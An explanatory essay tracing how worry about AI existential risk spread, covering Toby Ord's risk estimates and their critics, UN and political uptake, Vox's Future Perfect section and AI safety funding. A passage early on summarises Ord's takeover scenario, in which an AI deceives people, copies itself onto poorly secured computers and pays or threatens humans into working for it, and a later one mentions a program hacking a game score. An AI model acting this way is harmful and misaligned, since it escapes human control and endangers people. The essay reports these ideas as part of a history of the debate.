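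Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If only the AI figure were off by that much, the total would be between 12% and 36%. He also reached 1 in 6 by assuming that people would respond to the danger. If they kept mostly ignoring it, he guessed the risk would be 1 in 3. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected humanity to take out.

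### Fifty per cent times twenty

Ord reached his 10% figure for AI by multiplying two estimates. He gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future.

Ord took the 50% figure from what he described as the typical view of AI experts, which matched his own reading of the field. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues loosely supports it, since his hundred years falls between the 45 and 122 years that researchers gave, depending on how the question was worded.

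Ord based the 20% on argument. He reasoned that humans decide what happens to blackbirds and orangutans because of their intelligence and their ability to learn and work together, so a more intelligent machine could come to decide what happens to humans. He also relied on the familiar point that a machine pursuing almost any goal has reason to deceive people and seize control, and on the testimony of alignment researchers, who were finding the problem extremely hard. A system could take over without robots, he suggested, by copying itself onto millions of badly protected computers and then paying, threatening or enticing people into doing its physical work, much as Hitler and Stalin each started as one man and came to command vast armies through other people.

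The 20% is Ord's own estimate, not a survey result. The closest survey figure is the same survey's median of 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction, assuming the machines are built. Using 5% in Ord's calculation would reduce the AI risk to 2.5%, below his figure for engineered pandemics. His category is wider than the survey's, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, AI's first place in the table depends on Ord judging the control problem to be harder than the typical researcher did.

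Ord's response to anyone who preferred a figure like 2% was that the field is so uncertain that a little evidence can move an estimate by a factor of five, and that people should do much the same things at 2% as at 10%. He seems right about what to do, but estimates that move so easily make the ranking of risks less secure than the table suggests.

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, thought that even a 5% chance was a strong claim, since people would be bringing about a disaster that nobody wanted. Ord agreed that if the danger were obvious enough, one would hope nobody would finish the machine or turn it on, but he didn't think people could count on that. Nuclear powers had built arsenals that could destroy them, and some strategists had seen that as an advantage. He expected the evidence about AI to stay ambiguous, so some experts would put the danger at 50% and others at 2%, and those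 who said 2% would go ahead.

### Can anyone know such a number?

Humans have survived natural risks for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving them all would have been about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. AI has no such record, and Koehler noticed that Ord's estimates were highest for the risks with the least precedent. Ord agreed that the two were connected, because a long record is evidence that a risk is low, and without one the risk could be large. He added that new evidence could change the large, uncertain estimates most.

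The philosopher David Thorstad regards the same pattern as a warning sign. He calls it "regression to the inscrutable", meaning that concern drifts towards the risks that are hardest to check, and discusses it in his interview in *Evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*. He thinks the figures that specialists could check did badly. He wrote that most experts are "deeply skeptical" of the 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics, a claim that other users of the Effective Altruism Forum disputed.

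Pummer raised the point more gently, writing that the total could be 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 6, depending on how sceptical one should be about unprecedented events. Ord had already rejected that kind of scepticism in the podcast. He said that demanding proof of any radical claim may protect science from false alarms, but a person forming a belief should be realistic. He saw no reason to start with a near-zero probability that people would lose control of something cleverer than themselves. Koehler objected that this would have people worrying about everything they knew nothing about. Ord replied that there were positive reasons for concern about AI, namely the comparison with other species and the argument about instrumental goals. Someone unconvinced by those arguments therefore has no separate reason to accept his 10% figure.

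Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), pointed out that Ord mostly describes a machine seizing power, but also mentions deliberate misuse and people gradually handing over more decisions. Aird couldn't tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate included these. He also worried that readers would anchor on Ord's figures, since nobody else had published a set nearly as comprehensive.

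Later estimates were close to Ord's. The mathematician Olle Häggström put the risk over the next hundred years "somewhere in the same ballpark" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of a longer chain of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and by May 2022 had raised his estimate to more than 10% by 2070. He cautioned that adding premises tends to lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to give any one of them a very high probability. Both cite Ord, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

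### If the risk is high, is reducing it worth so much?

Another of Thorstad's criticisms grants Ord's figures. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts from a simple model that Ord had helped to develop. Suppose every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of catastrophe, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

With *r* at 1 in 6, that comes to five centuries' worth. Eliminating this century's risk while leaving later centuries' risk unchanged would raise it to six. That adds only one century because a later catastrophe will probably happen anyway. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.006 of a century when *r* is 1 in 6 and a whole century when *r* is 1 in 1,000. The case for reducing the risk is therefore stronger when the risk is low, which is a problem for the argument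 that reducing it matters enormously because it is high.

Ord's answer, reflected in his title, is that the present danger is a passage lasting a few centuries at most, after which humanity will either have failed or have permanently reduced the risk. If each later century carried a risk of only 1 in 10,000, removing a 1 in 6 risk now would add nearly 1,700 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad doubts that this safer period will come, and in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* he argues that leading models omit factors that make reducing existential risk many orders of magnitude less valuable. The argument from people alive today does not depend on any of this, but it supports treating existential risk as one serious problem among several.

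Pummer's other objections concern ethics. Some philosophers hold that creating happy people is not in itself good, while creating miserable people is bad. If so, a peaceful extinction might be welcome. Ord replies that nobody can be sure of such a view, so humanity should survive and keep its options open. Pummer answers that survival can also close off options, if it leads to an inescapable dystopia. These objections weaken Ord's case on AI less than his case on some other risks, because almost every ethical view condemns a permanent dystopia, and Pummer thinks dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than from other sources.

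### The same number four years later

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk to effective altruists on 4 February 2024, Ord reviewed his estimates. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For AI he found large changes in both directions. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that pushed towards victory whatever their opponents did. The leading systems of 2024 were language models, which are not inherently agents, so the scenario in the book no longer applied directly. They had also been trained on a huge amount of text about human values, so the remaining problem was making them care about those values. But the largest companies in the world were now racing each other. Governments had also begun to act, which he welcomed.

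Ord gave no new figures, saying that the old ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and that none had changed by that much. A sceptic could fairly ask what would change an estimate that stayed the same when its main scenario no longer fit. Ord's broader argument, that humans could lose the position their intelligence gave them, did not depend on game-playing agents, but he had said in 2020 that he would worry much less about a system that nobody could or would turn into an agent. By 2024 he expected people to make powerful agents out of language models. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that self-improving AI would probably not set off an intelligence explosion.

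### A book about catastrophe in March 2020

Ord had finished writing *The Precipice* before anyone had heard of Covid-19. On launch day, an extract about pandemics was the most-read article on the *Guardian*'s American site. He later said that a disaster upending everyone's life had been almost unthinkable in 2019 and became much easier to believe in afterwards.

The pandemic drew attention mainly to Ord's discussion of disease. Wiblin suggested that listeners anxious about the virus skip to the part on biological threats. In an interview of more than three hours, he and Ord spent about ten minutes on AI and about twenty on climate change. Wiblin admitted that this was a little odd for the biggest risk in the book, and explained that the show had already done many episodes on AI. Regular listeners knew the argument well, but newcomers had come for something else. The pandemic probably made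 the book's general message more persuasive and its claim about AI easier to overlook, though nobody can say how the book would have done without it.

### Johnson's sweet sixteen

On 22 September 2021 Boris Johnson told the UN General Assembly that mammal species last about a million years on average and that humans have existed for about 200,000. Scaled to a human life of eighty years, this makes humanity sixteen. He then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble" (Johnson 2021, *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*).

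Johnson was referring to climate change. The UN climate summit in Glasgow was forty days away, and almost all the rest of his speech was about coal, cars, cash and trees. He mentioned AI once, alongside robotics, as a way to produce more food. UN News reported the image of humanity's coming of age but did not mention Ord.

Ord's table puts the risk from climate change at a hundredth of the risk from AI. Johnson did not misquote him, since the line is about human power in general, and Ord had found while writing that climate change was harder to dismiss as an existential risk than he had expected. But a delegate listening in New York would not have learned from the speech that Ord's chief worry was AI. The British government's national AI strategy, published the same day, did mention the long-term risk from unaligned AGI.

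### What the United Nations took

Ord (2020) contributed directly to the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2020* (2020) with a piece titled *Existential risks to humanity*. The report's theme was the Anthropocene, the idea that human activity now shapes the planet. In the foreword, Achim Steiner, who ran the agency, wrote that "the dominant risk to our survival is ourselves". This is very close to Ord's view that human-made risks now dwarf natural ones, although anyone writing about the Anthropocene might have reached it independently. When WAER (2020), an American public radio station, carried the story that December, the line appeared alongside mentions of hurricanes, wildfires and dying species.

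The clearest trace of the book is in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), the plan that Secretary-General António Guterres presented that September. Guterres wrote that humanity gained the power to cause its own extinction "with the dawn of the nuclear age", which is also when Ord's precipice begins. He called for work to define and identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks", and said that future crises might be far worse than Covid-19. He proposed a global risk report every five years, an emergency platform for worldwide crises and a declaration on future generations. The United Nations lists *The Precipice* as a source in its *Acknowledgments and selected references*, but states there that listing a work does not mean endorsing it.

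Guterres did not name AI as an existential risk. His examples of the next extreme event include a pandemic, a war, a biological attack, a cyberattack and a nuclear event. His closest reference to AI, which Ord considered the largest risk, was "technological or scientific developments gone awry". He discussed AI separately, in a passage on digital technology, where he suggested regulation to keep it "aligned with shared global values". That phrase follows a list about internet access, personal data and discrimination online, which suggests that he did not mean the alignment problem Russell and Christian describe. The written contributions that the UN acknowledged included one on the AI economy by the investor Kai-Fu Lee.

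Effective altruists were still delighted. Within a week, finm and ab (2021) told the movement's forum, in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, that the UN was showing "unexpectedly strong interest" in its concerns. That was true of existential risk in general. Outside the movement, people could easily apply the word "existential" to the subject already in the news, as Global Issues' *The future of the UN* (2021) did with the climate crisis.

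Officials adopted Ord's broad concern about humanity's future but mostly left out AI, which he considered the largest risk. The broad concern suited a climate summit and a pandemic, and Ord had argued for it in terms that didn't require anyone to believe in superintelligence. Its adoption gives some support to the migration account, because Ord came from Bostrom's institute, while Guterres and Johnson were outsiders to the field and reached a far larger audience than it had. But the concern that spread was about humanity's future in general, and in these speeches and documents it seldom included AI.

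Ord's claim about AI reached people who already read papers on the subject. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) borrows his definition and cites his one in ten. It also uses his concept of a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe likelier without being one itself, to bring present-day AI into the discussion. His total of 1 in 6 reached a wider audience, but came to be presented as the risk of extinction alone. Stern (2023) noted that Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician, brought it up in a speech in Melbourne, and the title of Stern's piece, *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, mentions only extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise gives Ord's 1 in 6 as a probability of human extinction, with ten percentage points of it from AI, although Ord had told Wiblin that he was not claiming AI would cause extinction.

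## Vox's Future Perfect and the specialist media

Books and speeches occasionally took parts of the argument to a wider audience, and from October 2018 Vox, an American site that explains politics and policy to general readers, tried to do so every week. On 15 October it opened Future Perfect, a section that covers the world from an effective altruist's point of view. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the launch with a $380,000 grant over 14 months, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). The three writers were Dylan Matthews, a long-standing Vox correspondent; Abby Higgins; and Kelsey Piper, who had run Stanford's effective altruism group as a student.

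Matthews and Vox's co-founder Ezra Klein had been arguing about what deserved coverage since they both worked at the *Washington Post*. In *Future Perfect*, a talk to effective altruists in October 2019, Piper recalled that Klein used to say that if they covered what was really important, they would write only about malaria. Matt Herrick, spokesman for the section's funder, Rockefeller, also talked about poverty. He told Nieman Lab that lifting many people out of it would take bold ideas, and that newly wealthy donors were starting to bet on them. His explanation did not mention AI. The interest in AI came from the people Vox chose to run the section rather than from Rockefeller, which was outside the field.

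Future Perfect published three or four articles a week, a twice-weekly newsletter and a podcast. At that pace, the grant came to roughly $1,600 to $2,100 per article, though it also covered the newsletter and podcast. Unlike many departments at Vox, Future Perfect had no page-view targets. That mattered for a subject that rarely produces news, because a writer with a target can get more views from a quick piece on the president's latest remarks.

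### An editor's ten questions

Many of Vox's readers probably knew of AI risk only through Elon Musk, and Piper started with him. In *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence*, published less than three weeks after the launch, Piper (2018) wrote that the risk "isn't just a weird worry" of his. She made her full case on 21 December in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*.

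Kelsey Piper had several weeks to write her Vox article on AI risk and several more to revise it, and it ran to more than 5,000 words. She told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that her editor began by writing down about ten questions. These included whether people could just turn the AI off, whether AI can really get that smart, and what it would do. She and her editor had in mind a smart reader who had heard that effective altruists worried about AI and knew nothing else about the subject. The article first explains what AI is, because people use the term for so many things that they misunderstand each other. It then explains why many researchers think advanced AI could threaten humanity and why they want safety work to start now.

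Piper often heard the objection that concern about AI risk sounded like people in Silicon Valley deciding that Silicon Valley would save or destroy the world. She replied that people had expected very capable machines since the early days of computing, and that many of those working on the risk were at universities. She also said that in polls, people in Silicon Valley were more likely than the general public to dismiss it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* supports her first point, tracing the field back to Alan Turing, who died in 1954. Her point about universities is also true, but it doesn't show that new people had taken up the argument. As CHAI (2018) noted, Piper quoted Stuart Russell and Rosie Campbell, both from that centre. Readers who had heard the warning only from Musk now heard it from someone far better qualified, but Russell had been giving it since at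 least 2014.

While writing, Piper found a second way to reach sceptics, which was to start with the failures of software already in use. It is funny when a program hacks a game to give itself a high score, but not when a program that predicts who should get parole treats Black and white prisoners differently. She reasoned that such failures would grow if engineers made these systems much more powerful without changing the methods. Matthews had not seen the argument before and found it compelling. It does not require a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time, an idea many readers found sketchy.

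Brian Christian based a book on the same connection two years later. Both his version and Piper's leave open whether people could stop the failures, so her argument depends heavily on her answer to the question about turning the machine off.

*The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* continued to circulate among people already concerned about AI risk. CHAI headed its notice "CHAI Influences Vox Article". Giving Compass, a site for donors, recommended the piece and asked how donors could help address the lack of policy planning and joint work on safety. The EA Handbook (2020) included it in its readings on AI. Piper had written the article for readers new to the subject, but effective altruists also used it as an introduction. General readers don't leave records like these, so the article may have reached many more of them than this evidence suggests.

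### What "pretty well" could mean

In her 2019 talk, Piper said that about 10,000 people read nearly everything the section published in its first year, while its more popular articles reached millions. One on the backlash against plant-based meat got 2.5 million views in a few days. She said that articles on global health rarely reached many people beyond the regular readers, but that AI "does pretty well".

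That phrase could mean anything from somewhat more than 10,000 readers to a few million. It also covers both the section's reports on advances in AI and its articles making the case for worrying about them, and readers may have come mostly for the reports. Even an exact count of views would not show how many people finished a 5,000-word article.

Two other remarks by Piper narrow the range a little. In February 2019 she thought her most popular article so far was one about billionaires running for president, published the day the former Starbucks chief Howard Schultz said he might run. The long AI article had been out for two months by then, so it had probably drawn fewer readers. But when the moderator of her talk asked what would happen without grants, she said the section would probably publish more on AI and plant-based meat. AI articles evidently drew enough readers to seem commercially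 worthwhile.

It is also unclear how many of these readers were new to the subject. Piper called effective altruists "a huge part of our audience", though she was sure the section reached far beyond them. The 10,000 regulars were about four times the number of people who answered that year's survey of effective altruists, but many effective altruists never fill it in. Some readers were influential. Barack Obama had recommended some of the section's articles and senators often shared pieces about their own policies, but Piper did not say that any of these were about AI.

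GiveWell, which recommends charities that help the poor, asks its donors what led them to give, and those who named Vox gave about $250,000 in 2018. Piper credited Future Perfect with only part of that, since it had opened in October. Nobody had a comparable measure for the effect of its AI coverage. Piper could report only that some people had told her the article gave them a clear explanation to point others to.

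### The case against publicity

Some effective altruists thought that more readers might make things worse, and Piper described their reasoning in the talk. The public can easily pick up a simple story about AI, in which technology companies are about to do something stupid and governments should regulate them first. In the more complex story, anyone who builds very capable AI, whether a company, a government or a nonprofit, will face technical problems that are very hard to solve, and the results will probably be bad even under rules that look very cautious. If journalists persuade millions of people of the simple story and the complex one turns out to be true, the coverage may have hindered safety advocates and used up public goodwill they needed.

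One weakness of this argument is that people already had a story about AI from films and Musk, and newspapers were already repeating the conclusion without the reasoning. Readers would still get these careless accounts if more careful writers kept quiet. The two stories are also less opposed than they look, since a government could require companies to solve the technical problems before going further. But Russell's experience with the *Daily Telegraph* had shown that advocates had some reason to be wary of the press. Piper did not dismiss the worry, and asked effective altruists to email her when an article seemed likely to do more harm than good.

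A related idea, the "fidelity model", came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. In Wiblin's summary for his podcast with Harris, simplifying the movement's ideas often removes so much that people can't usefully act on what is left, so advocates should prefer formats that give people time to understand an idea, such as long podcasts. Piper agreed that hardly any complicated ideas stick after one 2,000-word article. She hoped that readers would see many articles over time, and that the most interested would go on to the experts.

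Her best argument for popular coverage holds even if readers understand little of the subject. She imagined a young person who finds the case for AI risk convincing and decides to work on it. Family and friends might say that they had heard of the problem and were glad someone was working on it. Or they might hear only "that weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". She thought the difference mattered to a lot of people choosing a career. Vague public approval is enough for this purpose. The argument against publicity concerns which laws people will support, and vague ideas could do real damage there. Both arguments could be right, in which case popular coverage would help the field recruit but make its politics harder.

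The fidelity model is direct evidence that some advocates preferred small audiences, so part of the quiet after 2015 may have been deliberate. That preference can't have been the only reason, because the model was about effective altruism in general, and there is little sign that its supporters were turning away editors who wanted articles on alignment. Tegmark and Russell were also writing books for general readers during this time. The preference fits in-house growth somewhat better than migration, because these advocates were deciding how fast to let their own movement grow, not following an audience that had left the general news. Caution affected even the section's name, as neither Vox nor, as far as Piper could tell, the movement wanted to call it anything like "Effective Altruism Vox".

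Wiblin also worried that readers would come to see these causes as liberal because Vox leaned to the centre-left. Piper didn't know whether that was a problem to fix, but she wanted outlets with other politics to cover existential risk too. At least one did. Quillette, which often criticises the left, published *The Apocalyptic Threat from Artificial Intelligence Isn’t Science Fiction* in 2020, arguing that it was time to start planning. American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023, so a partisan gap did not appear in these years. Vox may have done little to prevent one later, with headlines such as "The right refuses to take AI seriously", on a Future Perfect article by Matthews.

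### Podcasts, newsletters and forums

Outlets for people who already followed the subject could go into far more depth.

| Outlet | Began | What it offered | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 2013 | Long essays and book reviews by Scott Alexander | Readers who enjoy long arguments on many subjects |
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 2017 | Interviews, some of them three hours long | People deciding what to do with their careers |
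| Alignment Newsletter | 2018 | Weekly summaries of new research | Researchers and students |
| Alignment Forum | 2018 | Technical posts and discussion | Researchers |

Two of the four began in the same year as Future Perfect, while stories about dangerous AI made up a shrinking share of AI news. That counts against the retreat account and is a sign of where the growth was coming from. Rohin Shah started the newsletter as a doctoral student at Russell's centre. The forum is an offshoot of LessWrong that anyone can read but only approved members can post to directly.

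Downloads, subscriptions and page views measure different things, so they can't be used to rank these audiences by size or compare them with Future Perfect's 10,000 regulars. Wiblin told the podcast's listeners that most people found the show through personal recommendations. An audience that grows this way will consist largely of people who know someone already in it, so the podcast was well suited to deepening insiders' knowledge but not to reaching outsiders. When Piper came on to discuss her AI article, Wiblin did not go over the argument in detail because regular listeners had already heard several episodes about it. He also thought the idea had become "pretty widely accepted", which was truer of the people he talked to than of newspaper readers.

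Slate Star Codex was the easiest of the four for an outsider to come across. Alexander's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answered a critic who had said that imaginary superintelligent machines resemble modern capitalism, since both pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value. Alexander thought this was a good point and extended it. Evolution optimises for reproduction and politics for getting elected, so he placed corporations and future machines in a large class of "non-human optimizers" that have features in common. But he argued that the likeness has limits and does not show that the fear of machines is really a fear of companies. The blog's patient audience gave him room for this argument. Few newspapers would have done the same for a columnist, and the post makes little sense to anyone new to the debate.

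Specialist writers had also used Piper's question-and-answer format before she did. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* adapted Bostrom's book into that format and included the objection that AIs were not yet as smart as rats. Vox added an editor who didn't already know the answers and a site that people visited for other reasons, such as its *Game of Thrones* coverage.

### Who paid, and whether it mattered

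Rockefeller did not renew its grant. Piper said the foundation was not especially unhappy, but that the project had been a stretch from its usual work. The section continued with money from other donors. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Future Perfect* lists James McClave as a donor in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020–2021 and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. Vox's *Support Future Perfect* (October 2021) appealed for funds and described a constant search for new ways to pay for the work. By August 2022 the team had grown to nine.

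In 2019 Piper said that Future Perfect probably wouldn't take money directly from Open Philanthropy or the Centre for Effective Altruism, because readers, and possibly the writers, might then doubt that the writers were free to say what they thought. The section nonetheless took money from Animal Charity Evaluators, which is close to the effective altruism movement and whose staff Piper had used as a source for an article on animal advocacy before it became a donor. It later took a grant from a foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and for a time one of the movement's largest donors. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists the foundation as Building a Stronger Future. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud in December 2022. According to InfluenceWatch, a site critical of left-leaning nonprofits, the project funded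 by the grant was on hold by January 2023 and Vox planned to return most of the money.

Future Perfect has since lost senior people to Open Philanthropy, the funder Piper wanted to keep at a distance. Matthews left for Open Philanthropy in October 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*). Bryan Walsh, a senior editor who also wrote for Future Perfect, followed in August 2026, after the funder had renamed itself Coefficient Giving (Roush, 2026, *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*).

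James Murdoch's company, Lupa Systems, agreed in May to buy about half of Vox Media, reportedly for more than $300 million (Noveck, 2026, *James Murdoch vows ‘ambitious journalism and agenda-setting conversations’*), and completed the purchase on 8 July (Lupa Systems, 2026). On 20 August, Vox.com laid off four employees and narrowed its coverage to five core areas (Katz, 2026, *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition*). Piper was still writing about AI that autumn, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) devoted a section to her reporting from inside the AI company Anthropic.

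By then, donor-funded journalism about AI had become a political issue. In the conservative *Washington Examiner*, Crozier (2026) charged that *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. In November, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026) relayed a report of a more specific case from the American site ZeroHedge. Jasmine Sun, a new AI writer at the *New York Times*, had received $50,000 from the Omidyar Network, a charity whose shares in Anthropic were worth more than $55 million on their first day of trading. The *Times* ran her essay about Anthropic's employees on the day the company set its share price and did not disclose the grant. The charity replied that the journalists it supports have full editorial autonomy, and there is no direct evidence that it interfered.

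Vox's current guidelines (2026) rule out any influence by funders on content and promise disclosure when Vox writes about a company that is currently funding it. Future Perfect's writers may cover organisations they have personally given money to, if they say so where relevant. These rules would have required disclosure of a grant like Sun's only if the funder had counted as part of the story. They are also not designed for the likelier source of bias, that the writers believed in the cause before anyone paid them. Piper was open about this, and doubted that an AI desk at another outlet would do much good unless the outlet deliberately hired people with a background in effective altruism.

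The evidence that donors led Future Perfect to write more about AI is weak, at least for the early years. The section's first funder cared about poverty, and a later one cared about animals. By Piper's account, the grants let the section publish articles on global health that few people read, and without the grants it would have written more about AI.

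## Grant records: how much money, from whom, and for what

The Rockefeller Foundation's $380,000 for Future Perfect was small compared with what other donors were spending on AI safety itself. Grant records are a hard test for the retreat account because donors who give millions to a cause have not lost interest in it, regardless of newspaper coverage. But the records are easy to misread, because a single grant may pay for five years of work, two organisations may report the same money, and "AI safety" may cover both mathematical research on off switches and advice to defence officials.

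### Estimates of yearly spending

The earliest estimates, in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (February 2017), are $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. They cover organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, counting only part of the budget of those that also did other work. They exclude computer scientists who studied transparency or software verification for other reasons, and everyone working on near-term AI policy.

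These estimates count money when researchers spent it, not when a donor promised it, so Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, announced in 2015, adds nothing to that year's total. The article assumes that the institute's grantees spent 37% of their awards in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. For companies, it assumes that each safety researcher cost about $300,000 a year. A researcher who moved from a poorly funded nonprofit to OpenAI could therefore raise the total substantially even if their work changed little.

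The starting point looks about right. GiveWell's August 2015 overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, put the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million a year each. Those two had done nearly all the work on these risks in 2014.

Estimates for later years come from other people and measure other things.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
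|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by organisations working explicitly on risk from superintelligence |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | A forecast on the same definition; later summaries give about $9 million |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Spending on AI safety by effective altruists |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Toby Ord's range for spending on reducing the risk |

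The figures in this table don't establish a trend in spending, although read as a series they show a sixfold rise between 2016 and 2019 and then a possible fall of three quarters in a single year. Ord's range is consistent with a sharp fall, no change or further growth. The 2019 figure covers only one movement's spending, though few others were funding this work at the time.

Open Philanthropy's AI awards in 2016 came to $6.56 million, which happens to equal the estimate of what the whole field spent that year. The two totals are easy to confuse, but they cover largely different money, because $5.56 million of the awards was for five years of work at a centre that had only just opened.

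### Why Open Philanthropy came in

In two essays in May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, explained its interest in advanced AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify without being good at everything, for example by doing all the work of the scientists behind some revolutionary technology, or by performing, at about the cost of hiring people, the jobs that accounted for most of the world's wages.

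He put the chance of such AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

He gave surveys little weight. The one he considered most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, implied a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2024 (using the median) or 2034 (using the mean), but he thought the respondents had answered off the cuff. He also learned little from trends in computing power. He relied mostly on long technical conversations with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young researchers he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He warned that they were not a representative sample.

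The second essay made the case for spending money. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the three tests that Open Philanthropy used for any cause:

- Importance. If there was only a 10% chance that the work would matter within 20 years, its expected value was a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Karnofsky judged that the stakes were more than high enough to make up for this, compared with the American policy causes the foundation had looked at.
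- Neglectedness. Musk, the main donor of 2015, had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.
- Tractability. This had been his biggest doubt, since methods might change so much before transformative AI arrived that today's research would be useless. He changed his mind partly because 20 years no longer seemed too short, and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could start on.

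Karnofsky's argument was less alarming than Bostrom's. He expected AI to be good for the world on balance, and he thought a catastrophic accident, in which a capable system pursued the wrong goal, was not very likely because people would try to prevent it. He also worried that terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse AI. Open Philanthropy's grants are therefore good evidence that a large donor took the risk of catastrophe seriously, but not that it thought loss of control was probable.

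Karnofsky worried that he was in an "echo chamber", and his staff looked for critics. They spoke with 25 of the 35 AI researchers they approached and found fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the subject but seemed broadly supportive. This sample probably overstates support a little, because a few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of being sceptics declined to talk.

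He did not want the subject back in the headlines. He thought media accounts had already exaggerated the danger, and that more of them could lead to premature regulation or turn AI researchers against the whole topic. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* describes similar caution among the organisations, most of which did no outreach because they feared framing the issue badly. The field's largest donor therefore wanted it to grow without publicity, which helps explain how funding and news coverage could move in opposite directions after 2015.

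### The main grants

Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015 with $1.2 million towards the Future of Life Institute's research programme. From 2016 it made much larger commitments.

| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | August 2016 | $5.56 million | 5 years | $1.1 million |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | 3 years | $10 million |
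| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | $1.3 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | January 2019 | $55 million | 5 years | $11 million |
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years | $1.3 million |
| MIRI | February 2020 | $7.70 million | 2 years | $3.9 million |
| CHAI | January 2021 | $11.96 million | 5 years | $2.4 million |
| Georgetown centre, supplement | January 2021 | $8 million | not stated | – |
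| Georgetown centre | August 2021 | $38.92 million | 3 years | $13 million |

Stuart Russell's centre was the most conventional choice. Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on the risk than any other mainstream academic of similar standing, and hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the subject's place within computer science. Russell already had some money, including $280,000 from the American military's research agency and about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. But most of it was already committed, and he would not have announced a centre without much more. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, its staff forecast a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley —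 Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the renewal, which doubled the yearly amount. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away.

The grant to OpenAI is the hardest to classify. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered $10 million a year for general purposes, $30 million in total, and a partnership in which Karnofsky joined the board and helped oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work went into making AI more capable. It reasoned that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on risk. The foundation was therefore paying for influence over OpenAI. Counting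 all $30 million as safety spending would reflect the foundation's motive rather than the work OpenAI did.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI despite doubts about its research. In 2016 it gave $500,000 while declaring "strong reservations" about the work. The next year it gave $3.75 million and explained that it had doubted the value of MIRI's approach and found the technical quality hard to judge. In 2019 and 2020 it left the size of its grants to MIRI to a committee on support for effective altruism organisations.

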